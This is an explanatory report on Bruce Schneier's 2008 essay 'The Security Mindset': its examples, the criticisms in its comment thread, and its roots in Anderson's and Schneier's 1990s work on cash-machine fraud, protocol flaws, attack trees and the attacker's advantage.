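# Bruce Schneier's "The Security Mindset" (2008) and its roots in security engineering

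## What does Schneier's essay say?

The security mindset is Bruce Schneier's name for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and then exploit the failure. The idea comes from computer security, the branch of computing that deals with deliberate attacks, though Schneier explains it with ants, a bottle of liquid and a car in for service. Schneier is a security technologist who has written more than a dozen books and lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. His newsletter and blog reach over 250,000 readers, according to the Belfer Center's *Bruce Schneier*. Schneier (2008) reprinted the essay in the April issue of the newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, which he signed as founder and chief technology officer of the security company BT Counterpane.

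*Wired* magazine published Schneier's *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* on 20 March 2008. Five days later, he posted the same text on his blog as *The Security Mindset*. Readers have left 95 comments there, and a few of them challenge the essay's claims harder than Schneier does.

### The three examples

Uncle Milton Industries has sold ant farms since 1956. The box contains a card instead of ants. The buyer writes an address on the card, and the company mails a tube of live ants there. A friend of Schneier's found it odd that ants could come by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send them to anyone he named. The day after the essay appeared, Percival (2008) pointed out in *Security is Mathematics* that whoever designed the card had assumed buyers would write down their own address.

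The basic terms of security engineering apply to the ant case. A buyer who sends ants to an enemy is an adversary, an intelligent opponent who chooses actions to make a system fail. The unchecked address line is a vulnerability, a flaw that an adversary can use. A threat model states what a system protects, who might attack it, and what means those attackers have. For the ant card, it would include a householder who doesn't want ants and a prankster with a grudge and enough money to buy the toy. One of Schneier's readers observed that Amazon would deliver 1,500 live ladybugs to anyone for $10. Schneier replied that the ladybugs require a credit card number, while the ants are anonymous. The ladybugs are about as much of a nuisance as the ants, but a threat model has to record that their sender can be traced by name.

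SmartWater is a liquid that carries a code unique to one household. Owners paint it on their valuables so that the police can trace stolen goods. Schneier (2005), in *Smart Water*, joked that a better use would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police, and the 2008 essay repeats the joke. The scheme assumes that only the owner of a thing would ever mark it. Freedom to Tinker's *Tagging Technology* (2005), a blog post from the same day as Schneier's, worked out what a mark proves. If nobody can forge the tag, finding Schneier's tag on a television proves only that liquid from his bottle has been near it, not that he owns it. The tag is weak evidence of theft if Schneier lives next door and visits often. It is stronger evidence if he is a stranger and the tagged item was in a locked safe and matches something he reported stolen.

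Phil Cleary, SmartWater's co-inventor and a former detective, replied to the joke in the comments that a false claimant could just as well use an ultraviolet pen or note the serial number. Schneier agreed there that tagging has a security benefit. Then in January 2008, two months before the essay, *SmartWater Works* (Schneier, 2008) cited a study in which 74 per cent of the offenders interviewed said that a SmartWater sign would deter them from a break-in. Schneier warned that such interviews are prone to bias and that he didn't know who had paid for them. The first commenter found that the researcher had written the report for SmartWater's own company, so the figure deserves little weight. Still, Schneier left all of this out of the March essay, and a reader who knows only the essay could conclude that a product with an exploitable flaw isn't worth having.

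The car belonged to the family of a student at the University of Washington. Her post *Security Review* (2008), on the UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog, describes how she went to Michael's Toyota in Bellevue without her purse or any identification, gave the attendant her last name, and drove the car away. Her husband had dropped it off that morning, and only his name was on the title. Security engineers use the word protocol for a fixed sequence of messages by which people or machines identify each other or authorise something. In this protocol, the customer had to provide only a surname. The dealer assumed that nobody outside the owner's household would come in and give that name. Schneier asked whether anyone could collect a car that way. The student had already listed ways to learn a name: listen at the counter in the morning, guess a common one, or chat with customers on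 the dealer's shuttle van.

She didn't think the dealer needed to change anything, because the owner would discover the theft within hours, the police would look for the plates, cameras might have caught the thief's face, and some states punish a first offence with up to 20 years in prison. Schneier mentions that she considered whether the lax policy made sense, but not what she decided. He thinks the important step is to notice the weakness and question it. He treats working out what it costs and who is liable as domain expertise, the technical knowledge of a particular trade.

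### The course behind the essay

The student was taking CSE 484, an undergraduate computer security course that Tadayoshi Kohno taught in the winter of 2008 and that prompted Schneier's essay. Kohno had announced the course's aim the previous November in UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog's *How to think like a security professional* (2007), which already used the phrase "security mindset". He asked students to imagine an advertisement for a new product, the Miracle Foo. One reader thinks it looks cool and can't wait to own it, while another thinks it looks neat and wonders how somebody might subvert it. Kohno wanted to teach students to think like the second reader, partly because some of the technology he taught would be obsolete in ten years, but the habit would still apply to whatever replaced it.

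Students practised on the public UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog. Every week they had to post an article or a thoughtful comment, and at least two of their articles over the term had to be security reviews. The blog's instructions required each review to summarise the technology, name at least two assets and explain why they should be protected, identify at least two adversaries and at least two weaknesses, suggest possible defences, and judge the risks. A completed review was therefore a threat model with a risk assessment. Kohno introduced the questions behind these reviews in his opening lecture. In *Computer Security and Privacy*, Kohno (2008) asks what the assets are, what threatens them, who the adversaries are and what resources they have, and warns that working out what security means for a given system is often the hardest part of building it.

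The subjects were deliberately ordinary. On 11 January alone, UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog (2008) published reviews of parking meters, gym lockers, the ink tags in clothes shops, bus fares and safe deposit boxes. *(un)-Safe Deposit Box Security Review* expresses surprise at how insecure the boxes seemed and at how interesting such a mundane subject had turned out to be. According to the overview in University of Washington's *CSE 484* (2008), blog posts counted for only 10 per cent of the grade and programming projects for 40, and at least one project had students attack real programs by giving them more data than their allotted memory could hold. Anyone who failed to sign a code of ethics got a grade of zero.

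### Five claims, unevenly supported

Schneier opens by claiming that security people see the world differently. They can't enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it, or vote without trying to work out how to vote twice. The ants and the SmartWater joke illustrate this well, but they show only how Schneier himself thinks. The only person he compares himself with is the friend who was surprised that ants could be sent by post.

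He then says the habit is unnatural for most people, especially engineers, since good engineering means thinking about how to make things work. He gives no argument for this claim, which drew most of the criticism in the comments.

Schneier offers it as an opinion, prefaced with "I've often speculated", that the mindset is far harder to teach than domain expertise. The closest evidence is Kohno's course, but Schneier doesn't say whether it changed how the students think. Near the end he adds that anyone can exercise the mindset by looking at things from an attacker's point of view. This doesn't contradict his claim, because something can be hard to teach and still open to everyone. Percival rejected the claim outright, arguing that mathematics departments have been teaching the same habit for centuries.

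Schneier's most important claim is that a missing mindset explains a lot of bad security. He lists voting machines, electronic payment cards, medical devices, ID cards and internet protocols as examples. He argues that the designers are so busy getting the system to work that they never stop to notice how it might fail. But he doesn't show that the designers of any of these systems overlooked the possible failures, rather than noticing them and deciding that the fix cost too much.

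Finally, he thinks everybody would benefit from the security mindset, whatever their job. People would be more sceptical citizens and consumers, Facebook would be "totally different", and identity theft would fall. His oddest example is the people who looked up Britney Spears's medical records, who he says wouldn't have tried if they'd had the mindset, because they would have realised they'd be caught. But they might equally have found a way not to be caught. Schneier's list of benefits doesn't account for people who would misuse the mindset. Isaac King commented under the blog post in 2024 that it helps designers close holes but also helps attackers think of cleverer attacks.

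### Felten's harmless failures

The computer scientist Ed Felten took up the question of why anyone should care about the ant farm in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, posted on the blog *Freedom to Tinker* within a week of the essay's appearance. McGee's Musings' *designing with harmless failures in mind* (2008) quoted the post on 27 March. Felten observes that even Schneier names no terrible consequence of misdirected ants. Yet a person with the mindset finds the possibility irritating and remembers it. Felten calls such a case a harmless failure, an odd outcome that an adversary can cause but that does no direct harm. Security people dislike these failures because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous.

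Schneier's example was in the news that month. Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* had described it in *They Told You Not To Reply*, and Techdirt's *It Turns Out Plenty Of People Reply To DoNotReply.com* (2008) picked it up on 21 March. An airline emails its passengers about a delayed flight and, because it doesn't want to read replies, puts an address at donotreply.com in the "From" line. The address looks like an instruction, but donotreply.com is a working internet domain that anybody could have bought, and a Seattle programmer called Chet Faliszek bought it for fun in 2000. When passengers reply anyway, their replies go to Faliszek. He also gets the "bounces", automatic failure notices that mail systems return to the "From" address when a message is sent to an address that no longer exists. These sometimes include a copy of the original message.

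Most of the millions of messages a week were spam, and some of the rest were merely sad, such as pleas from people who couldn't get their new grills to light. Others could do harm. Capital One customers wrote in about their accounts. Yardville National Bank in New Jersey sent documents listing every computer it owned that lacked the latest security fixes, and Faliszek collected more than 200 of its reports, some with charts of the ten most vulnerable systems. A stray email is a nuisance and an internal maintenance report is routine, but together they gave a stranger a list of the bank's weakest machines. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008) also mentions mail from the Department of Homeland Security and from a military contractor in Iraq, and recommends the free fix of using a no-reply address at the company's own domain. The internet's technical standards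 also reserve certain names for mail that nobody should receive.

Felten says the senders could have avoided trouble in two ways. They could have thought hard about what might arrive at donotreply.com and realised that some of it was sensitive. Or they could have avoided the failure even though it looked harmless, because no good could come of it. He writes that the first approach protects people who are clever enough, while the second always protects them. He reasons that designers should be modest about their own cleverness, because somebody out there is cleverer and more motivated.

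"Always" is too strong, because the rule can only remove failures that someone has noticed. The first commenter on the post doubted that the senders had noticed anything; they probably just assumed that nobody would reply. Felten also doesn't count how often harmless failures add up to harmful ones. In his example, using a safe address took no extra effort. Demanding identification from every customer at a service desk would, which is presumably why Felten says only that security people stamp out such failures when they can. But the underlying worry is sound, since one unwanted catalogue is harmless and hundreds at once are an attack. A commenter called Stephen S recalled a notorious spammer who had told the press that people who didn't want his email could delete it. Strangers signed him up for catalogues on hundreds of websites, and he was flooded with paper mail. Each website had made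 the same assumption about addresses as the ant farm company.

### Don't engineers already study failure?

Within three hours of the blog post, a reader called Fred P objected that good engineering requires thinking about failures, intentional or not, and how to cope with them. YWo cited Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, which treats engineering as foreseeing failure, and complained that security people liked to think they were special when police officers and accountants do the same thing. Another commenter, vvpete, gave the example of choosing a bolt to join two expensive castings, where a lazy engineer picks the strongest bolt available but a better one may want the bolt to snap before the casting does.

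So engineers do think about how things fail. The best reply, from Pat Cahalan, concerned which failures they think about. An engineer asks what happens if the wind load exceeds some figure or lightning hits the line, events that nobody causes on purpose. Security people study what Cahalan called the engineered failure, which an intelligent party brings about deliberately. Kohno's opening lecture makes the same distinction: reliability deals with accidental failures, usability with users' mistakes, and security with failures that intelligent parties create intentionally. Some engineers in the thread recognised themselves in this. The commenter markm, a test engineer for 17 years, admitted to being paranoid about equipment breaking down by itself but not about people sabotaging it. DaveL, who had moved from engineering into security, thought engineers seldom follow a chain of "what if" steps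 in which each small opening makes the next one possible. These are only two practitioners' accounts, though both were describing their own trade.

In a comment on Felten's post, a reader called Richard took the engineers' case further. He argued that, given a few billion events, chance is more devious than any human adversary, and that both should be dealt with in the same way. An unnamed commenter replied with a good counterexample. Some file formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. A programmer can safely ignore the chance that the same string appears inside the attachment by accident, which the commenter put at 1 in 2^192. But if the program builds its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows those things can predict the string and plant it in a file, with a 1 in 100 chance or better of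 a match. Ordinary use would never reveal the problem, because the original estimate is correct for accidental matches and fails only when an adversary chooses the file's contents.

Richard did not change his mind. He explained that he models failures as if they were deliberate attacks, even when nobody is attacking, because that is the best way to get a system right. He may well be correct, but this amounts to saying that the best engineers think like an adversary, which is most of what Schneier wanted. The exchange does weaken Schneier's flat contrast between making things work and making things fail. Cahalan himself added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to.

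### Criminals and armed camps

Another commenter, Frank Wilhoit, asked what Schneier would say to people who overstate the similarity between the security mindset and the criminal one. Schneier called the similarities "pretty deep and essential" and said the difference was whether a person then makes the system safer or profits from the hole. The resemblance hurt a reader called Roxanne, who had lost job offers after telling interviewers that she had thought about how to steal from a shop. Working out how to do it had been part of preventing theft at her earlier jobs.

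The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, who claimed to have the mindset, thought it was often a curse for society, because a world that ran on it would be "an armed camp with a moat around it". He compared two kinds of department store. The expensive kind scatters its tills around the floor and has no guards at the door. The cheap kind puts every till by the exit, with guards and tag sensors, and charges a little less, perhaps because it loses less stock. Most people would rather live in a society like the first store, and they can, as long as thieves are few and insurance or the fear of punishment is enough to deal with them.

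This objection is to acting on every flaw, whereas Schneier had mainly asked people to notice flaws. It applies more strongly to Felten, whose rule is to remove the failure without waiting for proof of danger. The student in Bellevue had in effect sided with Templeton. She found the hole, described how someone could use it to steal a car, and recommended leaving it open because the police and the courts would deal with the rare thief. Her reasoning depends on the thief having to turn up in person, in front of a camera, for one car at a time. Templeton saw that this reasoning doesn't hold online, where wrongdoers can automate their work and reach everybody in bulk. He thought this was why the mindset had come back, but he still wanted people to resist it, "kicking and screaming".

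## Where did the idea come from?

Schneier had made most of the essay's points in the 1990s, when he wrote mainly about cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret or prove who sent them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, was making similar points about cash machines. Both started with systems that somebody had already broken, rather than with a general way of thinking, and asked why the designers hadn't expected the attacks.

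### How thieves robbed cash machines

In 1992 hundreds of people sued British banks and building societies over "phantom withdrawals", cash machine debits they said they had never made. The plaintiffs retained Anderson as an expert, and he spent part of that year finding out how the machines failed. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied statements from victims, and searched the literature. He published the results in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), though he didn't name every bank.

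Few of the thieves needed to break a code. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card on a housewife's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 with it. The statements the bank posted to her left out any transaction already listed on a cash machine statement, so the clerk could hide the thefts by getting a statement from a machine first. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her, and it found the thief only because he confessed. In Winchester, two men stood in queues and watched customers type their PINs, then picked up the customers' discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a 14-digit test sequence, which one bank had printed in its branch manual.

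Some banks made PINs easy to guess. A thief who steals a card and gets three tries at the PIN should have about a 1 in 3,333 chance of success. One bank advised customers to disguise a written-down PIN as a four-letter word in a grid of random letters, with the column of each letter standing for a digit. Such a grid contains only about two dozen words, so three tries gave the thief a 1 in 8 chance. Another institution issued the same PIN to every customer because of a programming error, and took a long time to notice because its staff saw only their own PINs.

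The designers wrongly assumed that criminals would have the skills of a government signals agency, which intercepts and breaks other countries' codes. Anderson traces this to the 1970s, when the companies developing cash machines brought in cryptographic expertise from government and adopted the military emphasis on secrecy. The designers worked hard to keep the PIN secret and gave much less thought to crooked staff. They also assumed that banks would know how to build a secure system from the parts they bought. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, but salesmen told Anderson that by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had installed security modules, the locked boxes that keep secret keys away from a bank's own programmers.

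Anderson did look for sophisticated attacks, and described one that would recover a key shared between banks for about £30,000 of specialist computer time, well within the means of organised crime. But only two of the technical weaknesses he listed had led to losses, and he thought both could just as well count as sloppy implementation.

Anderson's evidence is limited because he was working for one side in a lawsuit and describes cases rather than counting frauds by cause. His conclusion that most failures came from errors of implementation and management is therefore a judgement. A senior scientist from the US National Security Agency (NSA) supported it after hearing him speak at a Cambridge workshop in April 1993, saying that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

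Anderson concluded that designers should stop worrying about what might go wrong and systematically study what is likely to. Schneier's 2008 essay instead emphasizes imagining how a system could be defeated, and someone who does this with a cash machine may well think of code-breaking before a dropped receipt.

### Satan's computer

Some of the frauds did depend on a flaw in the protocol. These interested Anderson because protocols are hard to get right, even though a typical one consists of only two to five messages. He and Roger Needham explained why in their 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer*. Needham, then head of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, had been designing protocols since the 1970s.

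Most engineers assume that the computer is more or less good and the program is probably fairly bad. Anderson and Needham call this programming Murphy's computer, after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. But a protocol has to work over a network that an adversary may control. The adversary can alter messages at will, so the network may return subtly wrong answers at the worst moment.

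Their simplest example comes from one of Britain's largest banks, which wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight while its central computers were busy, so the machines had to check PINs by themselves. The magnetic strip on each card held the customer's account number A side by side with E(P), the PIN P encrypted with the bank's secret key. When the customer typed a PIN, the machine used its own copy of the key to check it against E(P). If the two matched, the machine paid out and charged account A.

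A thief needed only a card of his own and a device for writing on magnetic strips. He replaced his account number with the victim's, B, and left E(P) alone. Then he went to a machine and typed his own PIN. It agreed with E(P), so the machine paid out and charged account B. The thief never learned the victim's PIN and never broke the encryption. The machine had checked that he knew the PIN on the card, but nothing on the card showed that this PIN belonged to that account. (The ant farm's card has a similar gap, since nothing on it connects the address to the buyer.)

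The remedy is to encrypt the two numbers together, as E(A, P), so that the check fails if anyone changes the account number. Interbank standards already required this, but the bank's system predated them. Anderson had reported in 1993 that criminals took fifteen years to discover the trick. The Winchester pair used it too, and one of them wrote a document about it that apparently circulated in British prisons.

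The mathematician John Conway supplied another example. An amateur can take on two grandmasters at postal chess, playing white against one and black against the other, and copy each one's moves to the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the amateur will either beat one of them or draw with both. The same relay defeats a protocol that Needham published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Suppose Alice starts an exchange with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie forwards her opening message to Bob and pretends to be her. Bob replies with a secret number that only Alice can decrypt. Charlie can't read it, so he passes it to Alice, who decrypts it and returns the number to him, as the protocol requires. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob's reply had contained his name, Alice would have noticed that it didn't come from Charlie.

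Gavin Lowe pointed this out seventeen years later. It is hard to blame the delay on a missing mindset, because Needham was one of the most experienced protocol designers in the world and was thinking about adversaries the whole time. He and Anderson mostly recommend rules drawn from protocols that failed: state the security goals, put names in messages, and don't trust other people to keep their secrets. They also used formal logic to check protocols, but found that most of the work was writing down exactly what each message meant, after which any bug was usually obvious.

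### Schneier before the mindset

In 2008, Schneier contrasts making things work with making them fail but doesn't give a reason for the contrast. He had given one in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier, 1997), where he points out that if a word processor prints a page, its print function works. But a safe that opens to the right combination may also open to a safecracker, and its owner could use it every day without finding out. So a buyer can't tell a secure product from an insecure one by trying its features.

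Schneier goes further and claims, too strongly, that no amount of general testing by users will reveal a security flaw. One bank in Anderson's survey had cash machines that responded to a telephone card as though the previous customer's card had been inserted again. Thieves exploited this by watching people type their PINs, but a customer could also have discovered the flaw by inserting a telephone card by mistake.

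The same essay describes the kind of attacker who appears in the 2008 essay, one who ignores the designer's idea of how an attack should go. Schneier mentions art thieves who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chain saw, which defeats even an expensive home security system. His answer is a threat model, which he says should cover the system's users as well as its data, and should establish whether the owner must prevent an attack or only detect it. He thinks designers too often skip this work. He also complains that banks hide their break-ins while air-crash investigators publish what they find, a comparison Anderson had used to open his paper four years earlier.

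Schneier argued in 1997 that people learn to find flaws by repeatedly making and breaking systems. He developed the idea the following year in *Crypto-Gram*, in "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer" (Schneier, 1998). He was seeing about two new ciphers from amateurs every week, and he explained that their inventors' confidence meant little because anyone, including the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that he can't break himself. The hard part is to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying. Schneier tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to one of Schneier's friends. Each time the friend broke it, the amateur patched it and brought it back. Eventually the friend laid three sealed envelopes on the table, each containing an attack on the latest version. He told the amateur to take one and not come back until he had discovered the other two, and the amateur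 never came back.

Schneier recommends practising on ciphers that other people have already broken, without looking up how they did it, and then breaking a new one. His team spent over 1,000 hours analysing their own cipher, Twofish, and he says they would have had no confidence in the analysis if they hadn't all broken other designs first.

Schneier's own imagination had limits. In *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) recalls an NSA employee telling him about an attack so sneaky that Schneier didn't think it should count. "That's cheating," he said, and the man looked at him as if he had just arrived from Neptune. Schneier concluded that defending against cheating is a basic part of security engineering. His example is the smart card, a plastic card with a chip that holds a secret key. Cryptographers had concentrated on the messages going in and out of the card. Then researchers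 opened up a new kind of code-breaking by working out keys from how long the chip took over a calculation or how much power it used.

This 1999 column contains the closest early version of the 2008 argument. Schneier already contrasts conventional engineering with security engineering, which makes sure that things don't do what they shouldn't, even when an adversary is trying to make them fail in the worst way at the worst times. The wording is close enough to Anderson and Needham's to suggest that he had their paper in mind, though he doesn't cite it.

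### Putting a price on each attack

Two months later, in *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) offered a method for doing this kind of thinking on paper. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down in turn. Some branches are alternatives, of which the attacker needs only one, and others are steps, all of which the attacker must complete. The analyst estimates what each basic action would cost and works upwards. A set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest of them, and a set of joint steps costs their sum.

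He had already worked an example through in a patent application of December 1996. Schneier (1998), in *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, uses these invented prices for opening a safe:

- Cut the safe open: $10,000
- Pick the lock: $30,000
- Persuade the installer to install it badly: $100,000
- Learn the combination, by any one of these:
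  - Find it written down: $75,000
  - Threaten someone who knows it: $20,000
  - Bribe someone who knows it: $60,000
  - Blackmail someone who knows it: $100,000
  - Eavesdrop, which takes two steps: listen to a conversation ($20,000) and get someone to say the combination during it ($40,000)

Eavesdropping costs $60,000 because the attacker must complete both steps. The cheapest way to learn the combination is a threat, at $20,000, but cutting the safe open costs only $10,000. If the owner hires bodyguards for the staff and raises the price of a threat to $80,000, the safe still costs $10,000 to open. The owner has wasted the money unless the likely thieves have no cutting equipment. If they can't use any special equipment, the bodyguards help, but they raise the cost of opening the safe only to $60,000, because a bribe is then the cheapest option. Using the tree therefore depends on knowing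 who the attackers are. Schneier notes that organised criminals may accept the risk of jail, while bored graduate students usually won't try blackmail.

He used the same method on PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users worried about whether their keys were long enough, but the tree showed much easier ways to read a message, such as recording what someone types. In *Cryptographic Design Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (1998) had compared this preoccupation with codes to defending a house by putting one huge stake in the ground and hoping the attacker runs into it. He returned to the comparison in the 1999 article, writing that a longer key only makes the stake taller.

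The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on the analysts' list of attacks. If they miss an attack that is cheaper than everything on the list, the calculated price will be too high. The patent deals with this by adding branches for unknown attacks, with a low price if the analyst has spent little time looking and a high one if he has spent a lot. That price reflects the analyst's confidence, which can be misplaced, as the flaw in Needham's protocol went unnoticed for seventeen years. The article advises handing the tree to somebody else to add to, possibly over several months. It also remarks that making attack trees "requires a certain mindset and takes practice", nine years before Schneier published "The Security Mindset".

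Schneier's 2008 essay contrasts security people with engineers, but the attack-tree method owed a good deal to engineers. Reliability engineers used trees to study how equipment fails, and Weiss in 1991 and Amoroso in 1994 adapted these trees to security, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes Weiss's version as exactly the same formalism as attack trees, largely unnoticed until Schneier's article on them made it popular.

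In the patent, Schneier plays down the difference between safety and security. He calls the safety of a system its security "with entropy as the attacker" and says that the analysis can be exactly the same. But when a tree contains alternatives, the two can need different calculations. Schneier's rule takes the cheapest branch because an attacker can choose it. An engineer who worries about accidents has to combine the chances of all the branches, because nobody chooses which accident happens.

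### Anderson's textbook

Anderson brought this experience together in a textbook on security engineering, published in 2001 and revised in 2008 and 2020. He defines the subject as building systems that stay dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. Thinking like an attacker is therefore only part of the job, because engineers must also plan for accidental failures.

Anderson analyses a system by looking at four things. Policy is what the system is supposed to achieve, and mechanism is the equipment and procedures that carry out the policy. Assurance is how much people can rely on the mechanism. Incentive is what motivates guards to do their work properly and attackers to defeat them.

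Anderson applies this to the hijackers who took knives onto aircraft on 11 September 2001. Letting the knives through was a failure of policy rather than of the screeners, because the rules at the time allowed blades of up to three inches. The rules soon changed, but the mechanism remained weak because screening equipment has trouble detecting composite knives. Assurance was also poor, as screeners found fewer than half of the real weapons that went through. Yet the American government spent billions on screening passengers, while reinforced cockpit doors, which Anderson judges to have removed most of the risk, cost $100 million. He attributes this to incentives that reward officials for measures the public can see, which he calls "security theatre", a term he borrows from Schneier.

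The security mindset would help with parts of this analysis. Someone who habitually wonders how to get a weapon past a checkpoint might well have thought of a short knife or a composite one. But that habit alone wouldn't explain why a government that knew about the cockpit doors spent so much more on checkpoints.

Anderson thinks that security engineers need adversarial thinking, and he compares it to a chess player's skill. Just as chess players study games from the opening to the result, he thinks security engineers should study many successful attacks, including how they began, how they developed and what came of them. This is why his book is full of case histories, as his 1993 paper was.

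In the passage that Felten quoted from the 2008 essay, Schneier wonders how much of the mindset is innate and how much is teachable. It can be both, just as people with a talent for chess still have to study. But little in what either man wrote in the 1990s supports the idea that it is innate. Back then Schneier told beginners to break ciphers until they were good at it, and he had been designing and breaking ciphers himself for years when he told the man from the NSA that an attack was cheating.

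## Does the attacker have the advantage?

A designer who has to think of every attack, including those that feel like cheating, seems to have a harder job than the attacker. In 1997 Schneier wrote that the odds favour the attacker, because defenders have to protect against every possible vulnerability while an attacker needs to find only one. He added that attackers have more to gain from examining a system closely. He repeated both points that November in *The Challenge of Cryptography* (1997). He did not try to measure the advantage in either article.

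The attacker doesn't have the advantage everywhere. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) returns to his 2010 essay on cryptography, a field where the mathematics favours the defender. Adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no extra work and doubles the work of someone who tries every key, so 20 extra bits multiply that work by about a million. Schneier describes computer security as "much more balanced", a fast arms race in which each new attack brings a new defence, which is a milder claim than the one he made in 1997.

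### Paddy and Brian

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, tried to quantify the attacker's advantage. He imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with one million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in one billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year.

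In any one hour, a tester has a 1 in M chance of finding a particular bug. The chance of still having missed it after t hours is e^(−t/M), so:

- the chance of having found a given bug is 1 − e^(−t/M)
- the expected number of bugs found is N × (1 − e^(−t/M)), or about N × t/M when t is much smaller than M

Paddy therefore finds about one bug in a year (1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000). Brian does 10,000 times as much testing and finds about 10,000 bugs. But there are a million to find, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is only 1 per cent.

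Anderson gave different results in 2001, with Brian finding 100,000 bugs and having a 10 per cent chance of finding Paddy's. Those results would require 100,000,000 hours of testing a year, so the printed figure for Brian's hours is probably missing a zero. The correction strengthens the argument. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but on the stated inputs his chance by then is only 9.5 per cent. He would need 69 years to reach an even chance, while Paddy finds another bug every year.

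In the textbook's 2008 edition, the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* replaces Paddy with Ahmed, who works in Bin Laden's cave, and gives the correct figures of 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent. Anderson adds that drafting 50,000 computer science graduates would give Brian 100,000,000 hours a year. Even then, ten years of testing would give him a 63 per cent chance of finding Ahmed's bug, not the certainty Anderson suggests. In the 2020 edition's *Assurance and Sustainability*, Ahmed has half a dozen people and 10,000 hours, and Brian has 100,000,000 hours. Ahmed finds 10 bugs in a year and Brian finds about 100,000, which gives Brian a 10 per cent chance of knowing any one of Ahmed's. Anderson calls the chance that Brian knows all ten negligible, and by the formula it is about 1 in 16 billion.

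### Three ways out

Anderson considered three ways a defender might escape the attacker's advantage. He gave few figures for them, so most of the numbers below are this report's, calculated by applying his formulas to further cases.

Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs, or 10,000, matter for security. Paddy working alone would then find one a century. Anderson answers that Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers or swap information with other groups, and a team working 100,000 hours a year would again find one a year. Brian finds about 100 of the critical bugs, but his chance of having found Paddy's is still 1 per cent, because it doesn't depend on the total number of bugs. Anderson therefore says that having fewer critical bugs makes only a slight difference. He may be right for an army facing a terrorist organisation, but a small business whose likely attacker works alone would be much safer.

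A single fix might also remove a whole class of bugs. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold. If half the bugs are of this kind and a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, stops them all, Paddy finds one bug every two years instead of one a year. Brian would have needed 69 years to find half the bugs one at a time. In 2008 Anderson considered a case where 90 per cent of the flaws were stack overflows, so Paddy would find one bug every ten years once they were stopped. But he noted that the industry had taken many years to "sort-of-not-quite" fix them, while new kinds kept appearing.

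The last way to reduce the attacker's advantage is to keep the part of the product that guards the secrets small. Suppose this part is a thousandth of the product and contains 1,000 bugs, and that testing it alone finds each bug a thousand times sooner, after an average of 1,000,000 hours. Paddy still finds about one bug a year. But Brian, with 10,000,000 hours of testing, now has a 99.995 per cent chance of having found any given bug, and only about a 1 in 20 chance of having missed any of the thousand.

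Keeping the critical part small improves Brian's chance of knowing what Paddy knows, while the other two remedies only slow Paddy down. This is presumably why Anderson called simplicity the key to escaping the trap in 2008. He had little hope that big software companies would choose it, because a small trusted core makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. By 2020 he had added another remedy, which was to watch what breaks and fix it quickly.

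### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The example assumes every bug is equally hard to find. Anderson knew this was a simplification. The same chapter of the 2008 textbook reports that in large systems the chance of a test failing falls in proportion to 1/t, a pattern that bugs of equal difficulty wouldn't produce.

Brian does better if some bugs are easier to find than others. Extending Anderson's example again, suppose one bug in a hundred is a hundred times easier to find than the rest. Paddy then finds about two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. Brian has a 63 per cent chance of knowing the easy one but almost certainly doesn't know the hard one, so his chance of knowing a typical find of Paddy's rises from 1 per cent to about 32 per cent. His work therefore protects him well against attackers who use the first flaw they find, but poorly against those patient enough to look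 for another.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes a similar divide. An intelligence agency can combine flaws that are hard to use into a working attack, while less capable groups may have to wait for a flaw that gives immediate access. The paper also measures how often separate people report the same flaw. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

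Herr and colleagues found that 12.7 per cent of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities had been reported more than once. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier study by Andy Ozment found a rate of just under 8 per cent in Microsoft's security bulletins, based on only 14 rediscovered flaws. Herr and colleagues had published higher figures for the two browsers in July 2017, but lowered them after discovering that some of the "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing or from the same person reporting a flaw twice.

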